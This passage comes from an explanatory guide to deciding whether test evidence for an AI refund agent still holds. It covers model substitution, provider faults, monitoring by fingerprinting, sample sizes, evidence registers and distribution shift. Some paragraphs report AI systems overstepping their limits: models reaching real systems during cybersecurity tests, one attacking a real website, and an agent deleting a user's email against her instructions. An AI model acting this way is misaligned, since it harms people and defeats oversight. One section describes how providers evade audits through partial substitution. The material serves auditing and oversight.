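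One name can also cover several systems at once. Iacono points out that Anthropic could route requests for its model Claude Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered a safeguard. Companies that host the same openly available model may also run it differently. Some use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring one model, Kimi K2, at several hosts. In November 2025, the service run by the model's maker, Moonshot, stayed stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's service found another change in behaviour. In December, the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

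Sometimes a system changes without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its models' answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had many bad answers while others had none. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and caused the model to skip likely next words.

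The models kept their names throughout. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, so the retailer has good reason to record which service it uses to reach the model.

A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers complaints in March and April 2026 about Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and added an instruction to keep messages short. It had also introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. None of this affected the interface that other companies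 use to reach the models directly, so a customer who tested only that interface would have missed the problems.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) measured how much the software around a model can affect its decisions. The same small model handled 32 financial cases, first as a single agent and then as ten agents passing reports along a chain. Each arrangement made the same decisions in all five runs, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

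Han also ran the 32 cases through four dated releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release agreed with the first on every case, and the third and fourth each agreed with it on 29. Every changed decision became more cautious, for example holding a share instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases disagreed with the first on different cases, so the steady agreement rate concealed changes in individual decisions. Han doesn't claim that the newer decisions were worse, but a reviewer can no longer rely on the earlier test to describe them.

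If a provider offers dated versions, the retailer can pin one by requesting it every time. This protects against announced updates but doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. In Han's tests, a dated release of Claude Haiku with its randomness setting at zero still gave a different decision in one of 320 runs. He presents this as a counterexample, since a single event can't establish a rate.

### Testing which model an interface serves

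Customers usually can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send prompts and study the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one unexpected answer proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore collects many answers from both the provider's interface and a copy of the model that the customer trusts, and tests whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same system. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test counts the positions at which two answers have different characters or tokens (words or pieces of words). If answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do, the interface is probably serving something other than the trusted model.

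The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the model behind an interface with a trusted copy, and needs only one answer per prompt from the interface. The trusted copy typically produces 100 answers to the same prompt, and the customer uses that copy's probabilities to rank the interface's answer among them. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. A cluster at certain ranks suggests a substitute. But the customer needs full access to a trusted copy, which rules out any model its maker keeps secret.

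Without a trusted copy, a customer can compare the interface with its own past behaviour. Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor to do this. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers. Together these form a fingerprint. To compare an old fingerprint *X* with a new one *Y*, the software calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up:

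$$2E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here *E* means the average. The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other terms are the average distances between two old answers and between two new ones, which reflect the model's ordinary variation. If nothing has changed, the total should be close to zero. To judge whether the total is too far from zero, the software pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a distance at least as large as the real one. It reports a change when the evidence from successive fingerprints passes a threshold.

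The team tried the monitor on models it hosted itself, taking a fingerprint every hour. A change of model family, version, serving software or quantisation showed up in the next fingerprint. A small change in the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. If the retailer took a fingerprint every four hours, detecting that change would take three days, and the refund agent would handle 6,000 requests in that time.

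Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a cheaper method. They look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A slight change in the model can shift which token it favors, so these prompts are especially good at detecting changes, and using them cut costs by a factor of 30. Leshin and colleagues caution that the customer may have to find new prompts after each change.

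Some providers also return the probabilities behind each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test, usable only with those providers, that sends a single token, asks for one back and tracks its probabilities over time. The test could detect even one step of further training.

Such tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. At the initial rate of Anthropic's misrouting fault, about six of the 800 requests in a fingerprint would have gone to the wrong server. Because users tended to stay on one server, the monitor might also have received no bad answers while another customer received many.

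Dishonest providers are harder to catch than faulty ones. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider can greatly weaken the statistical tests by sending only a random share of requests to a cheaper model. It can also recognise well-known test prompts and use the right model for those. This is a practical concern for anyone who buys access through an unofficial reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), researchers checked 24 reseller interfaces. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official models. The failures are consistent with substitution but don't prove it.

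A customer could make cheating harder by fixing the random seed, the starting number for the model's random choices. As *DiFR* explains, a correct server then has very little freedom in what it answers. But the provider has to allow this. Han reports that Anthropic has never let customers set a seed, and that Claude Opus 5 also rejects requests to set the randomness to zero. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that need access to a model's internal workings, so it tests the reasoning summaries that hosted models return.

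Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a chip, which produces a signed measurement of the code and model loaded there. The customer compares this measurement with a published value. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers attestation the most robust defence against substitution in software. However, the provider must have suitable hardware, publish the values and use software that outsiders can verify. Even then, attestation wouldn't reveal something like Anthropic's compiler fault, because the signed software could be exactly what the company meant to run.

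None of these methods measures how well an agent decides refunds. A new model might respond differently to the test prompts but decide refunds just as well, or respond the same way and decide them worse. The retailer should rerun its own refund cases when a change is detected. Finding no change is useful evidence about the model line in the configuration list, but the instructions, memory and tools still need their own checks.

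### How many cases it takes to notice a worse model

A common response to a model change is to rerun a regression suite, a fixed set of cases with known answers. Suppose the old refund model got 2% of requests wrong and the new one gets 5% wrong, well over the 3% limit. At 2,000 requests a day, wrong decisions would rise from 40 to 100. If the suite has 50 cases and the retailer allows up to two mistakes, the new model still has a 54% chance of passing.

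To detect the difference reliably, the retailer needs many more cases. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the approximate number for each version is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0671}{0.0009} \approx 585$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. With the 400 cases from May and 400 for the new model, the power would be about 64%. With 100 for each version it would be about 21%, so the retailer would miss the decline roughly four times in five.

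Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the new model repeats half of the old one's mistakes, about 430 cases are enough, because the retailer can look directly at the cases where the two disagree. To do this, the retailer needs either the May result for each case, not just the total of 392 out of 400, or a way to run the old model again.

The regression suite also has to include the kinds of case that got worse. Anthropic tested its instruction about short messages for several weeks without seeing a decline. After the complaints, it ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and it then removed the instruction. When a regression suite shows no difference, a reviewer should ask how large a difference it could have detected and on which kinds of case.

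### When evidence expires

Like the claim itself, the evidence behind it can expire on a set date or when something happens, such as a switch to a new model. A date is easy to enforce, as with AIUC-1's quarterly tests, but the system may change the day after a test. Expiry triggered by an event can take effect at once, but only if someone notices the event. Han argues that approval should depend mainly on events, because his theory predicts that the ability to reproduce past decisions breaks when the system changes rather than fading steadily over time. The results from the four Claude releases fit this prediction, though 32 cases are weak support for a general rule.

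The August 2025 faults show why dates are still necessary. Anthropic published its account on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began. A customer who waited for the provider to announce an event would have relied on outdated evidence for those six weeks.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, combines dates and events in an Evidence Validity Register. For each piece of evidence, the register records the claim it supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the owner and the uncertainty. It also gives a review date, sometimes a final expiry date, and the changes that would trigger a new assessment. Finally, it lists the components the evidence depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, its importance and the size of the change determine what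 happens:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means someone records the change and carries on. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, though it can support an existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved. If the approval depended on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", whoever has authority over the approval must reconsider it.

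The retailer therefore doesn't have to repeat every test after one change. Srivastava illustrates this with his own hypothetical refund agent. After a major model change, the test of its refund limit becomes invalid, another test needs repeating, a monitoring drill needs only a review, and a fourth piece of evidence is unaffected. He describes the register as an unvalidated proposal and the table's entries as defaults that an organisation can tighten.

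The retailer's entries for the October change might look like this, again with invented details:

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | If the change is minor | If it is major |
|---|---|---|---|
| May accuracy test | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Test of whether the agent refers doubtful requests | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Measurement of how fast staff answer referrals | Relevant, because a new model may refer more requests | Review | Retest |
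| Test of the £150 cap, using payment requests sent directly to the payment software | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
| Drill with the stop switch | None, but it depends on the payment software | No effect | No effect |
| Vendor's security report | Lists no dependencies at all | Retest | Retest |

Because the provider replaced the model altogether, the change looks major, and the May accuracy result is invalid. Even if the retailer classed the change as a small update, the result would be marked "retest", and Srivastava doesn't allow evidence with that mark to support an expansion of the agent's authority. Paying refunds without approval would be an expansion, so the retailer has to run a new accuracy test either way.

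In other cases the outcome would depend on the labels, and people can reasonably disagree about them. In Srivastava's example, the refund limit sits on a server outside the model, yet he marks the test of that limit as critically dependent on the model. His result is "invalid", but a reviewer who considers the dependence peripheral, as in the retailer's table, would get "review". The retailer should agree on the labels before a change occurs, for the same reason it should set its error floor before a test.

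The provider's version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Iacono cites OpenAI's reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four benchmarks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, an update that might seem minor from its numbering.

### Unlisted dependencies and small changes that add up

The register works only if people know what their evidence depends on. Srivastava treats a record with no listed dependencies as defective and requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. The vendor's security report therefore needs repeating in the retailer's table. A record that lists some dependencies but omits an important one is more dangerous, because the register will show "no effect" when the unlisted component changes.

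Some dependencies, such as a workaround inside the provider's software, are almost impossible for a customer to list. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper compiler fault. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A retailer could still list the provider's service in its register as a single dependency, and treat a change in the interface's fingerprint as a change to that dependency.

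The register should also include orchestration, which is how a system arranges its agents, tools and steps, because Han's two arrangements of one model disagreed on half of the cases. Regulators may not ask for it. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) compared existing rules and standards and found no minimum requirements for controlling changes to orchestration.

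Many small changes can add up to a large one. Srivastava's table assesses changes one at a time, and he acknowledges that it doesn't model a long run of patches. He advises each organisation to set its own limit. The refund agent's instructions went from version 14 to version 17 through three small edits. If the accuracy test depends critically on the instructions, the table requires three reviews but no rerun of the test. Anthropic's experience suggests that a reviewer could easily approve an edit that makes the agent worse, such as a harmless-looking instruction to keep messages short.

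Regression tests don't solve this either. Suppose each of five edits adds 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. The agent's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, which exceeds the 3% limit. The retailer would need about 21,000 cases per version to detect the first increase alone, from 2% to 2.4%, so it would probably approve every edit. Comparing each new version with the last fully tested version, rather than the one just before it, makes the accumulated change visible. The retailer can also require a full rerun after, say, every fifth edit. Stability Monitor follows the first approach by comparing new fingerprints with the original baseline until it declares a change.

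### Rules for retesting in other fields

Recent activity is much weaker evidence of current competence for an AI agent than for a pilot. To carry passengers in the United States, the pilot in command must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days in the same category and class of aircraft, and in the same type if it requires a type rating. The rule makes sense because people lose skills they don't practise. An agent doesn't lose skills through disuse, so it could sit idle for 90 days and return unchanged. It could also handle 2,000 refunds on Monday and run on a different model on Tuesday.

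The rules for aviation software tools are closer to what the retailer needs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools used in certifying aircraft software. The applicant can reuse a tool's qualification if the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged. If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool has changed, it needs requalification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier work to repeat. Under these rules, the refund agent's October model change would call for requalification, and the move to a cloud company's interface would require the retailer to show that the new route is equivalent.

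Unlike Srivastava's table, DO-330 judges a change by whether it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives, however small the change appears. That seems the safer principle for an agent's instructions, where one line can matter more than a page. Srivastava's table is easier to apply, and the retailer could combine the two by calling a change a patch only after explaining why it shouldn't affect refund decisions. Zietsman applies aviation's rules to the documents that govern AI systems, such as an agent's instructions, which he thinks should state when they stop being valid. He doesn't propose applying the rules to whole AI systems, whose behaviour is too unpredictable for them.

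A company can also plan for changes in advance. Zietsman describes the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies what kinds of change its algorithm may undergo and what performance results would require a new submission. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act, but the retailer could still write its own plan. For example, the retailer could accept a new dated version of the model if the provider gives 30 days' notice and the new version passes a test of an agreed size before it handles live requests. The October replacement would have failed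 the notice condition if the retailer learned of it only afterwards.

The European standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 008, for repeated assessment of AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, an assessment can start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, a shift in the data or unusual performance. Software then gathers logs, test results and other evidence and compares them with thresholds the organisation has set. This would give the retailer a routine for responding to changes, but it would still have to choose measures that capture what it cares about. If it monitored only response times and complaint numbers, the agent could pass the assessment while refunding the wrong people.

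The April 2026 US bank guidance excludes agentic AI, so banks have to set their own retesting triggers for agents, as the retailer does.

### When the test environment was faulty

Evidence can also be unreliable because the test was flawed from the start. An evaluator may discover that the test environment didn't work as intended, even though the agent hasn't changed and the result hasn't expired.

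An October 2026 column in SC Media describes several recent failures to contain models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through external test environments. In a separate test that the company Irregular ran for OpenAI, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had internet access. The made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked that site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. One fault in an evaluator's environment can therefore affect several customers, including some who have no reason to suspect it, though these cases don't show that anyone's accuracy scores were wrong.

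The evaluator needs a record of every run to work out which results a fault affects. SC Media's columnist would include the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the list of targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the environment, the dates, and a reference to the stored evidence. For a refund test, the targets would be the practice versions of the order and payment systems. A written promise that the environment is isolated can't replace this record, because the evaluator needs the record most when the promise turns out to be false.

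Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outside evaluator ran the retailer's May test and discovers in November that one version of the test environment displayed the correct decision in the order notes. The run records show that 120 of the 400 cases used that version, and that all eight mistakes occurred in the other 280. The error rate on the unaffected cases was therefore 8 out of 280, or 2.9%, rather than 2%. If the records didn't include the environment's version, the retailer couldn't tell which cases were affected and would have to discard all 400.

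The retailer may hear about such a fault only if its contract requires the evaluator to report it. Many notification clauses cover incidents in the customer's own test, but the evaluator may discover the fault during someone else's. The columnist recommends a clause that covers any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's runs, and a right to have the evaluator check whether the fault affected past runs. The retailer should ask for both before the test begins, because the logs may be gone by the time a fault emerges. It should also list the test environment as a dependency in its register, so that a fault there triggers a retest just as a new model does.

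## Whether the tests cover the conditions of the proposed action

A current test of the right configuration still describes only the conditions in which the testers ran it. To see whether those match December's, the retailer can write both sets down, one variable at a time. A variable belongs on the list if a change in it could alter how often the agent is right or how much a mistake costs. For the refund agent, the list might look like this (all details invented):

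| Variable | May test | December |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | 85% ordinary domestic returns, 12.5% damaged-goods claims, 2.5% cross-border returns | 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Users | Customers returning things they bought for themselves | Also customers returning presents they bought for others |
| Data quality | Complete courier records | Courier scans up to two days late |
| Tools | A practice payment system that always replied | A live payment system that sometimes times out |
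| Volume | 400 cases, one at a time | Up to 2,000 a day, with a peak every evening |
| Time pressure | None | A decision promised within 24 hours |
| Adversaries | None | People who make false claims and share what works |
| Reversibility | Practice payments that moved no money | Payments the retailer can't recall |
| Cost of error | None | Up to £150 for each wrong payment |

A cross-border return here is one that a customer of the UK website posts from abroad. The May test does not show whether any of these differences will make the agent do worse in December. Mirto and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption in ordinary software testing that engineers can hold the operating conditions fixed. An agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and how people respond to it, so a test under fixed conditions covers less of its behaviour than it would of a calculator's.

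Guesses about which variables matter can be wrong. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the success of OpenAI's o1 model on a set of freelance programming jobs was not significantly related to what the jobs paid. It also reports that the length of the relevant footage made little or no difference to how well a small OpenAI model answered questions about videos. The retailer might likewise assume that a £140 refund is harder to decide than a £14 one, when the amount affects only the cost of a mistake. It can check by comparing the agent's success on large and small refunds in the test.

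Testers usually try cases one at a time, so they can easily overlook problems caused by high volume. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation. By Waymo's account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked and the staff fell behind, creating a backlog that a test of one car at one dark junction could not have revealed. Some cars stalled in streets that were already congested.

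The retailer's T3 plan has the same weakness, because the agent refers doubtful requests to staff. Suppose it normally refers 2% of 2,000 daily requests, or 40 a day. If late courier scans cause it to refer 30%, staff receive 600 and miss the four-hour limit for answering them, even though every referral was sensible.

Volume can also matter within a single task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had deleted mail from her inbox against her instructions. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which she said had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She believed that her real inbox, which was much larger, had triggered compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a session to make room for more, and that the summary had left out her instruction to wait. We have only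 her account, but the mechanism is plausible, and a small test inbox would never trigger it. A refund agent could have the same problem with a customer who has sent 60 messages, so the retailer should include some very long cases in its tests.

### A different mix, a different right answer or a different cost

Distribution shift is a difference between the tested cases and the new ones, and its different forms need different remedies. The mix of cases can change while the agent remains equally good at each kind. The right answer to the same case can change. Mistakes can also become more harmful even if the mix and the right answers stay the same. The retailer could face all of these in December.

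If the test included enough cases of every kind, the retailer can correct for a change in the mix of requests. It averages the accuracies for each kind, weighting each by the share of requests it expects to be of that kind.

Old test results are harder to reuse when the right answer has changed. Suppose the retailer normally accepts returns for 30 days but, for purchases in November and December, extends the period to 31 January. A 40-day-old return that the agent correctly refused in May would now qualify for a refund. If the agent's instructions stayed the same, the retailer could regrade the agent's old decisions under the new policy. If 12 of the 392 correct decisions were refusals that the new policy would reverse, the score would fall to 380 out of 400, or 95%. But the retailer would surely add the new policy to the agent's instructions. That might change the agent's decisions too,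 and the retailer could find out how only by running the test again.

Often nobody knows exactly how the right answer has changed. A photograph of a torn coat might be good evidence of damage in May but poor evidence in December, if more people have learned to fake such pictures by then. The request looks the same, and the retailer can't work out how often the agent now pays a fraudster by rearranging the May results. It needs recent cases in which it has established the truth some other way, such as by inspecting the returned coats.

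Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AUROC measures how well the model's risk scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

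Epic had developed the model on records from three other health systems between 2013 and 2015, so the patients and the record-keeping differed. The definition of sepsis also differed, which may account for part of the gap. A hospital could not have worked out Michigan's result from Epic's figures alone. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These results are old and come from a much simpler kind of system than an AI agent, but they are still a good reason to ask where a vendor got its figures and what it counted as a correct answer.

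The cost of an agent's mistakes can change while its accuracy stays the same, so a reviewer who looks only at accuracy will miss the change. Suppose the average mistake cost the retailer £30 in May and will cost £50 in December because people buy more expensive things. At 40 mistakes a day, the daily loss rises from £1,200 to £2,000. The retailer can calculate this without running new cases if it knows which mistakes the agent makes and what each one costs. Averages don't help with mistakes that the retailer's floors rule out altogether, such as overpayments. If staff no longer have an hour to cancel a payment over Christmas, a mistake that used to be a nuisance may become one that the floors rule out.

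### Reweighting the May result

The May results describe the old model, but they can still show what a 98% score would have meant for December if nothing else had changed, and the retailer will need the same calculation for its next test. The invented results by kind of case were:

| Kind of case | Right in May | Accuracy | Share in May | Expected share in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domestic return | 337 of 340 | 99.1% | 85% | 50% |
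| Damaged-goods claim | 46 of 50 | 92% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Cross-border return | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.5% | 20% |

If *w* is the December share of each kind of case and *a* is the accuracy on it, the expected accuracy is the sum of the products:

$$A_{\text{Dec}} = \sum_k w_k a_k = 0.5 \times \frac{337}{340} + 0.3 \times \frac{46}{50} + 0.2 \times \frac{9}{10} \approx 0.952$$

The score drops from 98% to about 95%, although the agent is no worse at anything. The new error rate of 4.8% exceeds the retailer's 3% limit. At 2,000 requests a day, the agent would make about 97 wrong decisions instead of 40. If each one costs £50 rather than £30, the daily loss would be about £4,850, four times the May figure.

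The 95% is also much less certain than the 98% it came from. In December each of the ten cross-border cases stands for 40 requests a day. Had the agent got one more of them wrong, the estimate would have dropped by two percentage points, whereas one more mistake on an ordinary return would have cost about 0.15 of a point. Nine successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the bottom of that range, the December figure is:

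$$0.5 \times 0.991 + 0.3 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.56 \approx 0.88$$

That would mean over 230 wrong decisions a day. At the top of the range, accuracy would be about 97% and the agent would just meet the floor. Both figures treat the other two accuracies as exact, but those are estimates too. A score of 46 out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 81% to 98%. So the retailer can't tell from the May test whether the agent would pass in December, mainly because the test had only ten cross-border cases.

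Excluding cross-border returns from the competence claim would still leave the error rate above 3%. Ordinary returns would make up 62.5% of the remaining requests and damaged-goods claims 37.5%, for an accuracy of about 96.4%. The retailer would have to send some of the damaged-goods claims to staff as well, or improve the agent.

The calculation depends on a forecast of December's mix of requests, so the retailer should repeat it with other mixes. If cross-border returns are 10% of requests and ordinary ones 60%, the expected accuracy is about 96%. The retailer can look for a plausible range of mixes in last December's records.

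Reweighting also depends on the choice of categories, because it assumes that a damaged-goods claim in December is as hard as one in May. Suppose that 40 of the 50 claims in May came with a photograph, and the agent got 39 of those right but only seven of the ten without one. If half of December's claims have no photograph, accuracy on damaged goods drops from 92% to about 84%, and overall accuracy to about 93%. Splitting the category reveals this problem but leaves the retailer with another group of only ten cases. If the retailer splits by photograph, country and value together, it will soon have categories with one case or none.

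### A kind of case nobody tested

If a kind of case never appeared in the test, the sum has a term with no accuracy to put in it. Suppose 5% of December's requests come from customers whose parcel the courier delivered to a neighbour, and the May test had no such cases. Even if the estimate of 95.2% holds for everything else, the overall accuracy could be anywhere between these two values:

$$0.95 \times 0.952 \approx 0.904 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95 \times 0.952 + 0.05 \approx 0.954$$

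The lower figure assumes the agent gets every new case wrong, and the upper one assumes it gets them all right. Using the average accuracy for the new cases would give a single figure, but it would assume the agent handles them as well as the tested ones, which is what the test was meant to measure. The retailer can test some neighbour cases, send them all to staff, or accept the lower figure and see whether the plan still makes sense. For a kind of case that makes up 0.1% of requests, the last option may be reasonable unless the mistakes are very expensive.

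Tests can also miss a condition that affects every case. The May testers never ran the agent against a payment system that times out. Reweighting the results can't correct for this, because the testers measured accuracy on every kind of case with a system that always replied.

### How well test results carry over to real work

A retailer without its own test may want to rely on a public benchmark, a shared set of tasks on which developers compare their agents. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely such tasks resemble people's jobs. The study collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations and work activities. Human annotators checked 90 sampled examples and agreed with the model's matches about 90% of the time.

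The benchmark tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples covered management, and 0.3% covered legal work. The tasks mostly tested skills in getting information and working with computers, and hardly tested dealing with other people, which is a large part of handling refunds. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. A retailer can apply the same method to its own work by sorting last December's requests and the test cases into the same categories and looking for categories with no test cases.

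Their study also looked at how success changes with the number of distinct steps a task takes. Even in software engineering, where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks got more complex. The researchers define an agent's autonomy level as the greatest complexity *k* at which its success rate *SR* still meets a threshold *H* chosen by the user:

$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \geq H\}$$

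Suppose the refund agent gets 99% of two-step refunds right, 97% of four-step ones and 90% of eight-step ones. With a threshold of 97%, the retailer would let it handle refunds of up to four steps. As written, the formula picks the highest level that passes even if an easier one fails. This can happen, since the agents in the study struggled with finding information and coordination, particularly on simpler tasks. Checking the success rate at every level is safer than relying only on the highest level that passes.

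Tasks taken from real companies give a more direct comparison. *AlphaEval* (2026) presents 94 tasks built from the requirements of companies that use agents in their main business. The best combination of model and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step) was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in another scaffold, Codex. Average scores by field ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Newer models may well have raised all of these scores, but a 32-point gap between fields is still a reason not to use an agent's overall score to predict how it will do in one of them.

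METR found larger differences when it compared fields by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's 2025 comparison, leading models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for mathematics, science questions and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Horizons have grown a great deal since then. The figures were also rough, because METR worked largely from published scores and had to assume how quickly success on screen tasks falls as tasks get longer. Still, an agent that issues refunds through a staff website and one that sends commands directly to the payment software could easily differ in the same way, even if both use the same model.

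An automatic grader may also pass work that a person would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether agents have fixed faults in real open-source projects. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, almost all of which had passed the tests. The reviewers didn't know who had written each fix.

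Maintainers disagree about which fixes to accept, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the software. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

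The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a fix after review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. A smaller, earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), also judged whether code was ready to use by checking its documentation, tests and formatting as well as whether it worked.

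The retailer's automatic check might only confirm that the agent paid the right amount to the right card, while a customer service manager would also reject a rude message or a missing case note. The retailer could copy the design by asking managers to judge a mix of the agent's decisions and old decisions by staff, without saying which are which. If the managers reject 5% of the staff decisions, a 5% rejection rate for the agent would not suggest that it does worse than staff.

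Tests can underestimate an agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million. A test with a lower limit would have underestimated them. The paper also mentions web tests in which every agent gets stuck on pop-ups or CAPTCHAs, which may or may not exist where the agent will work. Reading the logs of failed cases shows what stopped the agent, which can't be learned from the score alone.

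In medicine, the gap has appeared in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, which found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The retailer cannot use any of this evidence to calculate how much to lower its own score, because the gaps vary with the field, the scaffold and the grader, and most of the measurements come from programming.

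### Predicting success on a single case

An average over a category may still be too coarse for deciding whether to let an agent pay one particular refund unattended. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing in advance which group a task belonged to would be far more useful than knowing the average.

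Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict success from what a task demands. In their method, ADeLe, a language model follows written rules to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding what other people think. The researchers then test an AI model on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. The model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

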